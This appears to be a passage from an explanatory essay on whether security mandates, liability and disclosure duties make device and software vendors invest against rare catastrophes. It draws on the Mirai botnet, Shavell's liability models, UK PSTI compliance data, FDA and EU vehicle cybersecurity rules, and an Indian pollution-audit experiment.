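# Do security mandates, liability and disclosure duties make vendors invest against rare catastrophes?

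## Why would a vendor spend too little on preventing rare disasters?

Governments have several legal ways to make companies spend more on safety. A mandate is a legal requirement that a product or company must meet before any harm occurs. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it did not. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public, its customers or a regulator about risks, practices or incidents. Vendors, the companies that make and sell devices, programs or AI models, are subject to all of these in some places and to some degree.

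The economic case for such laws starts from the harm that vendors cause but do not pay for. This unpaid harm is greatest for rare catastrophes, which are unlikely in any given year but may cause more harm than the responsible company could pay for. A company can ignore such a risk for decades and look well managed the whole time.

### Harm to strangers: the Mirai botnet

On 21 October 2016, many people in the United States could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter for most of the day. Attackers had sent a flood of junk traffic to Dyn, a company that translated the sites' names into network addresses, without breaking into the sites themselves. The traffic came from a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under an attacker's remote control. A program called Mirai had hijacked the machines, which were mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers.

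*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed how the Mirai malware spread. Mirai probed random internet addresses for devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, a second program logged in and installed the malware, and the newly infected device began probing for others. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

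The owners of those devices lost very little. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that one Mirai attack, on the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, cost them about $324,000 in extra bandwidth and electricity, or roughly $13.50 for each of the 24,000 devices (Krebs on Security, 2018). Schneier (2016), in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, told Congress that the hijacked devices still worked fine, so their owners had no reason to care, and that the sellers had already moved on to newer models. He called the harm "invisible pollution" because it fell on other people. At the same hearing, Kevin Fu, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said that a manufacturer lost almost nothing by selling a badly secured product and gained nothing by selling a well secured one (*Security Experts Call For Regulation On IoT Cybersecurity*,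 2016).

Customers did notice one attack, in November 2016, when a Mirai variant knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. But the outage was a bug, and the attacker said at trial that he had only wanted to control the routers quietly, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. A competent attacker has good reason to leave the owner undisturbed.

Vendors could have prevented much of this. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices ended up in the botnet. Bursztein, who worked on the same study, lists remedies that were already known in 2016: no default passwords, automatic updates, and a limit on repeated login attempts.

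Buyers would pay more for the safer camera, giving the vendor a reason to build it, if they bore the harm and could judge the risk. According to Schneier's *New IoT Security Regulations* (2018), neither condition holds, because buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, and courts had traditionally not held software makers liable for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use. California passed a mandate against shared factory passwords that year, but Business Law Today points out that only public attorneys can enforce it and individuals cannot sue under it.

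Mirai caused widespread disruption but was not a catastrophe, and the vendor did not pay for the damage. Rare catastrophes add another problem, because even a vendor that is held liable may be unable to pay for all the damage.

### What the vendor weighs

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put both difficulties into one line. A firm that faces only the threat of damages chooses its spending on care, x, so as to minimise

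x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. The harm is h and the firm's assets are y. Victims can't collect more than the firm has, so the most it can lose is the smaller of the two, min(h, y). The chance that victims sue is q, which can also account for courts that decline to hold the firm liable, since the effect on the firm is the same. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two expressions are equal only if a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full.

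Take a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve the chance, to 1 in 2,000. The vendor is worth $10 billion. What the measure is worth depends on who is counting:

| Who decides, and what is at stake | Yearly gain from the measure | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society: the full $100 billion | 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million | Yes |
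| The firm: its own $10 billion, if courts always hold it liable | 0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million | No |
| The firm, if courts hold it liable half the time | half of $5 million = $2.5 million | No |
| The same firm, with a $1 million yearly fine for going without the measure | $3.5 million | No |
| The same firm, with a ban on selling without the measure and $500 million of yearly profit at stake | $502.5 million | Yes |

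In the third row, the measure is worth two and a half times its price to society but only an eighth of its price to the firm. The firm doesn't have to be wicked or stupid for this to happen. Concern for its reputation doesn't solve the problem either. If customers would leave after a disaster whatever the courts decided, the firm's gain would rise back towards $5 million but no further, because lost customers and court awards come out of the same $10 billion.

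The fine in the fourth row is too small to work, even on the table's favourable assumption that inspectors catch the firm every year. The expected fine has to reach $17.5 million a year to close the gap. If inspectors find only one missing measure in ten, the fine has to be $175 million. A $10 billion firm can pay that, which is the main advantage of penalising the missing measure rather than the disaster. A fine that falls due only after the disaster adds no deterrent when the firm has already lost everything.

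A ban on sale works because it puts the profit from the whole product at risk every year, whether or not a disaster happens. With $500 million at stake, even a 3.5 percent yearly chance of detection is enough to make the vendor comply. But a vendor that earns less than about $20 million from the product will leave the market rather than pay for the measure. That may be the right outcome for a product this dangerous, but it is a bad one if the regulator has picked a useless measure.

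A disclosure duty can raise q by helping victims trace harm to its source, but in the example, raising q from one half to one only increases the gain from $2.5 million to $5 million. Disclosure can also help buyers choose, which matters a good deal when the buyers are at risk but very little when strangers are. Disclosure alone does not change the maximum the firm can lose.

The example also counts only the benefit of preventing a disaster, whereas real safety measures often prevent ordinary losses too. If the same $20 million also prevented $18 million a year in ordinary outages and small lawsuits, the firm would spend it without any law. We should therefore expect vendors to be reasonably good at taking precautions that pay for themselves by preventing everyday problems, and to neglect those that only protect against a disaster that has never happened.

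### Firms that cannot pay, and what regulation can do about it

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages deters it too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formalized the idea. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant which could cause billions in losses.

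The utility may build the plant too carelessly, and it may also build a plant that should not be built at all. The second error is easy to overlook. The vendor in the example causes $100 million of expected harm a year but expects to pay only $10 million, even if courts always hold it liable. If its product yields $50 million a year in benefits, selling it will look like good business to the vendor but leave society worse off.

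Shavell also found that when a firm can lose no more than it is worth, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Care only lowers the chance of having to pay under strict liability, whereas a firm that takes proper care under negligence never has to pay. In the example, a firm under strict liability buys the $20 million measure only if it is worth at least $40 billion, because cutting the chance of losing that much by 1 in 2,000 saves $20 million on average. Under negligence, if courts never err and treat the measure as the standard of proper care, the threshold is $20 billion, because the measure removes the whole 1 in 1,000 chance of paying. A $10 billion vendor would not buy the measure under either rule.

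A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's small case, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards $70,000 of liability that the person could never have paid anyway. If the law compels the purchase, the effect on prevention depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm has taken precautions. Full cover for the vendor in the example would cost, at a fair price, $100 million a year without the measure and $50 million with it. An insurer that can check offers a $50 million discount for a $20 million outlay, and the vendor takes it. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the vendor loses even the $5 million incentive it had without insurance. Shavell gives the example of training plant operators, which is harder to verify than the presence of a safety device. Software engineering seems closer to the training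 than to the device.

His other remedies are imperfect too. A minimum-assets rule shuts out firms that could pay for the expected harm of their activity but not for the worst case. Extending liability to a parent company helps if the parent has money and control. The threat of prison can deter people who would not be deterred by losing the firm's assets, but at considerable cost to society. Direct regulation does not depend on the firm's assets, but it works only as far as the regulator knows what to require, and a firm that complies still does not pay for the remaining harm.

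Shavell (1983) analyses that last trade-off in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. He names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually understand their own operations better than officials do, which often favours liability. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors draw salaries every year. Regulation is favoured when firms have few assets or are unlikely to be sued.

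In the formal model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard suited to the average firm. Firms that pose less risk than average then overspend on prevention, and riskier firms underspend. Liability avoids this problem, but it weakens as the chance of suit (q) and the firm's assets (y) fall. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Liability alone does better than regulation alone when firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65 percent. At $60,000 and 50 percent, regulation alone does better.

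Using both a mandate and liability is best in the first two cases. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because fear of a suit leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. In the third case, that fear is too weak to push any firm past the standard, so adding liability changes nothing. The most dangerous firm in that case behaves as if its $100,000 of potential harm were $30,000. The vendor in the $100 billion example, with courts holding it liable half the time, behaves as if the harm were $5 billion, a twentieth of the actual amount. By the model's logic, this vendor falls well within the third case, where a mandate is needed to make firms take more care.

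The model is not a case against liability in general, because it gives each firm only one possible accident. A real vendor also causes many small harms that it can easily pay for, and the threat of a suit still deters those. The model also assumes that the regulator knows which precautions reduce the risk, which is a safer assumption for milk pasteurisation (one of Shavell's examples) than for a technology a few years old. Finally, the model is theoretical, and whether firms with limited assets actually take less care is an empirical question. Hazardous industries offer some evidence on it.

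The argument so far assumes that the firm knows the odds of a disaster, but it may not. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of striking during a manager's ten years in the job. A manager who cancels the $20 million-a-year measure visibly saves $200 million over that time and has a 99 percent chance of seeing no disaster. Keeping the measure raises that chance only to 99.5 percent, so both choices will usually lead to the same disaster-free record. The firm might come to see each quiet year as proof that the risk was exaggerated. If it concludes that the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the $2.5 million gain it expects from the measure shrinks to $250,000.

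If the disaster happens, the firm can dismiss the manager and withhold pay but can hardly recover billions, so the manager's losses are capped, as the firm's are. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, a later article by Shavell, takes this limited power to punish employees as its premise. All of this is inferred from the odds, not from evidence about how managers behave, and some managers surely worry more than the odds warrant. But where firms do underestimate a risk that the regulator understands, regulation has a further advantage in Shavell's 1983 model, because a standard does not depend on what the firm believes.

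### How researchers can tell whether a law worked

Firms rarely publish what they spend on safety, and the figures they do publish are hard to compare. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

Documents are the weakest evidence of a vendor's investment in security. Vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw and what response to expect, are easy to find and count. So are self-declarations, in which vendors state that they meet a rule. But a vendor can write either quickly without changing its product. Budgets and security staff are better evidence, though a vendor can spend money on the wrong things. Engineering practice is better still, including whether devices tested in a laboratory still accept a factory password, how many days pass between the report of a flaw and its patch, and how long updates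 continue after sale. Incidents such as infections and break-ins rank above that, and the harm itself, in money or lives, ranks highest.

Moving down this list brings a study closer to what people care about, but makes it harder to attribute a change to a particular law or vendor. Mirai shows the difficulty, even though it was one of the most conspicuous botnets on record and the researchers studying it were unusually well equipped. Antonakakis and colleagues saw its probes arrive from 55.4 million internet addresses, around ninety times the peak number of infected devices, largely because devices keep changing addresses. When they tried to identify the infected devices, they could name a type, model or maker for only 31.5 percent of the responses they had collected.

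A simple before-and-after comparison will mislead whichever stand-in measure is used, because security practice changes for many reasons besides law. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms under a new law with the change among firms outside it. For example, if the share of vendors with a disclosure policy rises from 20 to 45 percent where the law applies and from 18 to 28 percent where it does not, the estimated effect of the law is 25 minus 10, or 15 percentage points.

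The estimate assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that the law doesn't affect the comparison group, which is doubtful for software. Schneier predicted in 2016 and 2018 that vendors would meet the rules of one large market and then sell the same improved version everywhere, because maintaining two versions makes no sense. To the extent that he is right, the comparison firms improve too, and the method understates the law's effect.

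Disasters this rare provide little evidence of whether a safety measure works. Suppose 100 vendors each run the 1 in 1,000 annual risk for ten years. The chance that no disaster occurs is about 37 percent without the measure and about 61 percent if all of them adopt it and it halves the risk. A decade with no disaster, or with one, is therefore only weak evidence about whether the measure works. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved risk at the conventional level of statistical significance, a study would need about 47,000 firm-years with the measure and as many without. With 100 vendors in each group, that would take 470 years and include some 70 disasters at $100 billion each. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to study engineering practice and smaller failures that happen often enough to count, and then argue separately that what prevents those failures also makes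 the large disaster less likely.

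## Did security laws for consumer devices change what manufacturers do?

Since 29 April 2024, vendors have had to meet three security rules to sell a new internet-connected consumer device in the United Kingdom. The rules come from the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (PSTI) and its 2023 regulations. They cover cameras, televisions, phones, door locks, toys and most other connected products, but not laptops or desktop computers.

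The password rule bans factory passwords that are common to many devices, easy to guess or based on a counter. The contact rule requires the vendor to publish a way to report security flaws, and to state when it will acknowledge a report and send progress updates. The support-period rule requires the vendor to publish how long, at minimum, the product will get security updates. Only the password rule affects how the device works, and a vendor can satisfy the other two with a web page. PSTI sets no deadline for fixing a reported flaw and no minimum length of support, so a vendor can comply while promising only one year of updates.

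Manufacturers declare their own compliance, and no outside body checks a product before sale. Importers and shops have duties too. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned, gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. The authorities can also stop sales and order recalls.

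California and the European Union chose different requirements:

| | California SB-327 | UK PSTI | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, or chosen by the owner | Unique to each device, or chosen by the owner | Secure default settings and access control |
| Reports of flaws | No specific rule | Published contact and response times | Disclosure policy, plus reports of exploited flaws to the authorities |
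| Security updates | No specific rule | Published period of any length | Updates for the product's expected life, normally at least five years |
| In force | January 2020 | April 2024 | Reporting from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't address passwords directly, according to *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for device owners. It is much stricter on updates than Britain's PSTI. Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán note in *Missing, Present and Conflicting* that it sets a five-year minimum, while PSTI only requires vendors to state a period. But the full product requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. So far vendors only have to report incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, a duty that began on 11 September 2026. Less than three months of reporting can't show whether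 vendors build safer products, so PSTI is the better test for now.

### More vendors publish a way to report flaws

The longest record of what vendors do comes from Copper Horse, a British security consultancy. Every year since 2018, its researchers have listed the vendors of popular connected devices in online shops around the world and searched each vendor's website for a vulnerability disclosure policy. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share with a policy rose from 9.7 percent in 2018 to 27.1 percent in 2022. It fell to 24.0 percent in 2023, then rose to 35.6 percent in 2024 and 40.5 percent in 2025. The 2023 fall occurred because the list grew by more than a hundred vendors, many of them probably less established.

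These headline figures understate the growth after 2022 because the vendors added in 2023 pulled the later figures down. The share rose by an average of 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025, which makes the law seem to have had no effect. On the enlarged list, the share rose by 11.6 points in the year PSTI took effect, the largest jump in the series, and by 4.9 points in the year after.

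A stricter test, which a vendor passes only if its policy also gives response times, as PSTI's contact rule requires, gives better evidence.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors on the list | 446 | 458 | 491 |
| No policy | 339 (76.0%) | 295 (64.4%) | 292 (59.5%) |
| Policy without response times | 65 (14.6%) | 66 (14.4%) | 63 (12.8%) |
| Policy with response times | 42 (9.4%) | 97 (21.2%) | 136 (27.7%) |

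Between 2023 and 2025, the number of vendors with a policy rose by 92, and the number whose policy gives response times rose by 94. Nearly all of the increase was therefore in policies that give response times, as British law requires. If vendors had only been gradually adopting good practice, some of the new policies would presumably have left out response times, as most policies did in 2023. Australia published matching rules in 2025, which may account for a few of the later policies.

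Some vendors also mention the law on their websites. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) reports that Casio offered no way to report a flaw in 2023 but had a page headed "PSTI Report a Vulnerability" by 2024. More than a dozen other companies also referred to PSTI on their websites.

The list is global and includes vendors that may never sell in Britain, so the 40.5 percent is not a compliance rate. Even so, adoption is slow for something so easy. By Panesar and colleagues' figures, roughly 260 of the vendors that stayed on the list had no policy in 2024, and only 24 of them adopted one over the next year. Vendors new to the list were less likely to have a policy. Of the 68 that Copper Horse added in 2025, 16 had one (24 percent), compared with 183 of the 423 already on the list (43 percent). In a market with many new vendors,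 existing vendors therefore have to keep adopting policies just to stop the average from falling.

### Was British law the cause?

If PSTI caused the rise, vendors on sale in British shops should have improved more than vendors on sale elsewhere. Copper Horse has collected some data on this since 2022, by checking the vendors of popular devices at a handful of shops in each market. For the shops with figures in all of the last three years, the shares with a policy were:

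| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (Amazon UK, Currys, John Lewis) | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Europe (five shops) | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US (Best Buy, Target, Walmart) | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The full British sample, which gained three more shops in 2024, went from 73 percent that year to 86 percent in 2025. (Panesar and colleagues' text swaps the European and American totals for 2025, but their counts for each shop give the ones above.)

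From 2023 to 2024, the British share rose by 13 points, compared with 5 in Europe and 7 in the United States. A difference-in-differences estimate would put the law's effect at 5 to 8 points. The samples are so small that the margin of error is more than 25 points either way, so the estimate is compatible with a large effect or with none. Even that margin assumes that each shop's vendors were drawn independently, when the same brands appear in several shops.

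The next year, the American share rose by 32 points, well ahead of the British rise, although no American law required vendors to have a policy. A change in sampling may explain much of this. In 2025 Copper Horse limited its count to 15 vendors per shop, as it had done in Britain the year before. Walmart's sample shrank from 29 vendors to 15 and Best Buy's from 23 to 15. If the vendors that dropped out were mostly obscure brands without a policy, the shares would have risen without any vendor changing anything.

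The 2024 counts give an upper bound on this effect. At Best Buy, 13 of 23 vendors had a policy. If all 13 had been among the 15 most popular, the limit alone would have raised the share to 87 percent, the figure Copper Horse recorded in 2025. The same assumption for all three American shops gives 29 of 42, or 69 percent. The limit could therefore account for up to 24 of the 32 points, though it may account for far fewer. In Europe it could account for up to 7 of 16 points. Target is a useful check because its sample grew from 12 vendors to 15, and its share rose only from 67 to 73 percent. But the limit cannot explain the whole rise at Walmart, where the most favourable assumption gives 53 percent for 2024 and the actual share in 2025 was 73 percent.

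Some of the remaining American rise is probably spillover from Britain. Schneier predicted that vendors would sell the same improved product everywhere, and his prediction applies especially to web pages, which are visible in every country. When a vendor publishes a policy to satisfy the British regulator, Walmart's score rises along with Currys'. Larger samples would not solve this problem, because researchers would still be comparing shops. To measure the effect, they would have to compare vendors that sell in Britain with vendors that do not.

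A shop's score can also rise because the shop stops stocking vendors without a policy, which British shops have a legal reason to do. In 2025, every sampled vendor at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with 9 of 15 at Amazon UK.

Comparing vendors by home region is rougher but avoids the change in shop sampling. From 2023 to 2024, the share with a policy rose from 19 to 40 percent among vendors with headquarters in Europe, including Britain. It rose from 29 to 38 percent in North America and from 25 to 34 percent in Asia. European vendors probably depend more on British customers, so if PSTI worked, their share should have risen more than the others', and it rose about 12 points more. But they also had the most reason to prepare for the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024.

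The response times and the vendors' own references to PSTI are more persuasive than any of these comparisons. The law probably caused many of the new policies, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how many. Vendors can also adopt policies without a law. Outside its consumer survey, Copper Horse tracks 48 vendors of connected equipment for businesses, and 42 of them already had a policy in 2023. Unlike most consumers, corporate buyers can ask about security and judge the answer.

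### What vendors had to do to comply

Just before the law took effect, DSIT's contractors tried to survey 394 vendors about their readiness, but only 33 took part. Some of the others were reluctant because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply, so the 33 were probably better prepared than most. Of the 33, 19 said they already published a way to report flaws in all their products. When the contractors looked for public evidence of this from 70 vendors, they found it for only 24.

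At least 85 percent of the 33 thought it likely that they would meet each rule by the deadline. But SafeShark, a testing company, examined 124 products within a day of the deadline and judged that 92 failed, according to a press release in Vigilance Security Magazine. SafeShark sells compliance tests, which gives it an interest in finding failures. But it found disclosure information on 41 percent of vendors' websites, between the 34 percent that the contractors found in their own search and the 58 percent that vendors reported about themselves.

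The survey also asked what vendors had done, or planned to do, to comply. Of the 31 that answered:

- 27 had familiarised themselves with the law
- 25 had prepared a self-declaration
- 21 had taken legal advice
- 16 had arranged outside tests
- 15 had changed the information at the point of sale

Outside tests may lead to engineering work, but most of what manufacturers do to comply is paperwork. In interviews, vendors said that the requirements were generally straightforward, except for the duty to state a support period. They were more worried about unsold stock and about which products the law covered. Hoover complied in another way, by blocking new sign-ups to one of its appliance apps from the day PSTI took effect, and cited the law as the reason.

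Vendors can publish a policy on reporting security flaws without running the process it describes. Casio's new policy page led to a form that outsiders could not open, yet the company passed Copper Horse's stricter test. Citizen's policy covered the app for its smartwatch but not the watch. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025. Panesar and colleagues also looked at response records on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for vendors. Exercise machine maker Peloton had met the platform's recommended response times for 11 percent of reports, and barbecue maker Weber for 33 percent.

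Hangzhou XiongMai, whose components were in many of the devices that Mirai hijacked, also passes the stricter test. This is an improvement because researchers who find a flaw in its products now have somewhere to report it, but passing is only weak evidence of how many flaws those products have.

The Cyber Resilience Act may not solve this problem. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft technical standard for handling vulnerabilities under the Act because it would let vendors take flaw reports through an ordinary customer service address. In their experience, this has been disastrous for people reporting flaws.

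### How long vendors promise to send updates

A support period takes only a line of text to publish, but it commits the vendor to years of engineering work. The law seems to have had a quick effect on this. A few months before it took effect, the British consumer group Which? found that 31 percent of 224 brands clearly stated how long they would support their products (*Big brands leaving customers in the dark about abandoning support*). Soon after the law took effect, Which? found that 76 of 128 brands did (59 percent; *How long will your smart tech last?*). The second survey covered different brands and used information from vendors' websites instead of relying on their answers, so the real improvement may be smaller. Some brands changed their policies only after Which? contacted them, according to The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*.

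A disclosure duty can lengthen support if vendors are embarrassed to publish a short period. Between the two surveys, LG increased its support period for washing machines from two years to five. But Beko, which had never given Which? a clear policy, now promised one year, and AEG promised two. Which? estimates that a washing machine lasts about eleven years.

Vetrivel and colleagues' study suggests that a legal minimum influences how long manufacturers promise updates more than a duty to disclose the period does. They collected update information from more than 34,000 product pages in European online shops. At two shops in the Netherlands, where a consumer regulator has demanded disclosure of support periods since 2020, the most common periods for internet cameras were 12 and 24 months. For televisions, EU rules require eight years, which was also the most common period, promised for up to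 93.5 percent of televisions on some websites. A vendor can keep old updates available without writing new ones. Televisions would also probably get longer support than cheap cameras anyway, but a gap of six or seven years is hard to explain by product type alone.

The same study shows that British buyers often do not see the information when they need it. On Amazon's UK site, 0.4 percent of internet cameras were listed with an end date for updates, and no printers, speakers or watches were. PSTI requires the vendor to publish the update period, so it may appear on the vendor's website, where few shoppers will look. The two Dutch shops gave a period for 62 and 77 percent of cameras, probably because the Dutch regulator made its demand directly to large retailers.

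The Dutch figures are unreliable. Both shops gave support periods for 24 of the same camera models, and for half of these the periods differed. One shop told the researchers that it based its periods on "internal case studies". When the researchers checked 15 of that shop's cameras against the vendors' websites, only three periods matched, and in nearly all the other cases the vendor promised longer support. The shop seems to have listed its own estimates, and a shopper who relied on them could pass over the better-supported camera.

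Disclosure is rarer in the United States, which has no comparable federal duty. The Federal Trade Commission's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that staff spent up to three minutes on each of 184 product pages and found no support period on 163 of them (89 percent). Comparing the remaining 11 percent with Which?'s 59 percent would exaggerate the effect of British law, because Which? asked brands directly, twice, and also searched their websites. SafeShark's check is a closer match because it also looked at product pages, and it found a support date on about a quarter. When the FTC's staff added a Google search, they found some support information for 64 products (35 percent). British law probably made a difference, but a much smaller one than the gap between 11 and 59 percent would suggest.

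The worst results came from online marketplaces. In the law's first two days, Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* looked at 282 listings for cameras and doorbells and could not find a compliant support policy for 248. These included all 82 listings on Temu, 98 of 100 on eBay and 68 of 100 on Amazon. Many products had no brand, and so no website where a policy could appear. Parliament did not make marketplaces responsible under PSTI, despite a request from Which?. When an unbranded camera is shipped from abroad, that can leave nobody the regulator can easily act against.

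### Passwords

The password rule is the only part of PSTI that requires a change to the device, and it targets the weakness that Mirai used. Complying costs more than publishing a web page, because a vendor must load a different password onto every unit or redesign the set-up process. But the vendor pays for this once, whereas the cost of patching old products continues for as long as people use them.

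Factory passwords seem to be uncommon now. *Am I Just Dumb?* cites a survey of 270 consumer devices, in which researchers could obtain documentation for 170. About eight of those 170 (4.7 percent) came with a default password, according to their documentation. The paper also examined six devices itself and found no shared password on any of them. The only camera among the six, a Tapo C210, keeps its local account switched off until the owner creates a password.

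These figures come from documents and a very small test, and a manual would not reveal a password that a vendor had hidden in the software. They also cannot show which law, if any, caused the change. California's SB-327 is the obvious candidate for an early effect because it banned shared factory passwords four years before PSTI did. But no one seems to have made a comparable count before 2020, and there is no well-known case of a public attorney enforcing SB-327. Technology also changed over the same period. Many devices now make the owner create an account in a phone app, which reduces the need for a factory password. In DSIT's survey, 17 of 33 vendors had already met the password rule for all their products before it became binding, and another six considered it irrelevant to them.

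### Enforcement so far

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces PSTI and can take five kinds of action against a vendor in breach, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It has concentrated on advice. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* says that it assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 vendors' disclosure policies in the year to March 2026. The report describes this work as support for "corrective action" and as groundwork for later enforcement. Its account of the year's PSTI work mentions no fine or formal notice. OPSS's published list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 includes actions on products such as cables, doors and toys, but none under PSTI.

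This may help explain why vendors have mostly taken only the cheap steps. Suppose a vendor puts the yearly chance of a £10 million fine at 1 in 1,000. Its expected fine is then £10,000 a year, which is enough to justify a web page for security reports and perhaps someone to read them, but not a team of engineers to patch old cameras. The power to stop sales could be a much stronger threat if vendors expected OPSS to use it.

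The government has begun an interim review of the law. In August 2026 it was still asking businesses about their costs and difficulties, according to an invitation to a discussion with officials (TechWorks, *UK DDCMS*, 2026).

OPSS has been tougher in other markets. When it suspected problems with a type of safety glass, it inspected 28 British manufacturers without warning. None could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance. OPSS served nine notices prohibiting sales and sent warnings to 25 of the companies. They had completed 88 percent of the corrective actions by the time OPSS published its findings in March 2026.

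## Do independently checked rules work better than self-declared ones?

A vendor can sell a camera in Britain after declaring itself that the product meets the security rules. But a heart monitor in the United States or a car in the European Union needs approval before it can be sold, and that approval now covers cybersecurity.

### Approval before sale

In December 2022, Congress added section 524B, which covers "cyber devices", to the main US law on drugs and medical devices. These are roughly devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Before selling one, the manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities, details of the device's security controls and a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial and open-source components in its code. Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to reject an application that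 doesn't meet these requirements without reviewing the rest, according to a legal note on JD Supra.

An FDA refusal delays all profit from the product, so the threat is much like a ban on sale. But the FDA does not seem to have published how many applications it has refused over security, and there is no good comparison of devices designed before and after the law. The available accounts come mostly from people who sell advice. *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026), a blog post by the security company MedCrypt, tells manufacturers that complete documents are no longer enough and that the FDA wants sufficient evidence. A specialist interviewed for Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026* expected the agency to move from reviewing plans to auditing how well security works after sale. So the FDA has probably mostly checked documents,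 though an official does at least read them.

Section 524B also applies only to new applications. A manufacturer can keep selling a pump that the FDA cleared in 2015, as long as it makes no change that requires a new review.

UN Regulation 155, the European rule for cars, has no such gap. It makes approval depend on a security management system that covers a car's development and life, as BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024) explains. Each new car also needs a certificate that it is protected against 70 vulnerabilities, according to Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations*. The rule has applied to new designs since July 2022 and to every new car sold in the EU since July 2024, Carscoops reports. The 2024 deadline forced manufacturers to decide what to do with designs that predated the rule.

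Several manufacturers dropped models because of the rule. Porsche said that compliance would mean redeveloping the electrical architecture of the petrol Macan, which dates from 2014, and of the Boxster and Cayman. S&P Global Mobility checked nine models that the press said had been dropped because of the rule and confirmed five, the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. DW reported that Volkswagen managers gave the same reason for ending the Up and the Transporter T6.1, so the total is probably at least seven.

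These withdrawals are the clearest sign in either industry that a security rule changed what vendors sell. They also fit the prediction that a vendor will leave the market when a precaution costs more than the product earns. Most of the models were old or sold in small numbers, and the Transporter's platform was due to end soon, so the rule mainly made vendors retire them sooner. Porsche planned to keep selling its petrol models in countries with looser rules, so Schneier's prediction that vendors will sell one improved version everywhere does not always hold, at least for designs that are expensive to change.

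The withdrawals do not show whether the cars still on sale are harder to hack. Better evidence on the value of outside checks comes from pollution and workplace safety, where researchers could measure the harm itself.

### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in India, the High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around two cities and, for a random half of them, changed the audits in four ways:

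- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also remeasured pollution at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been filling in the gaps:

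| Share of readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent remeasurements | 19% | 14% |

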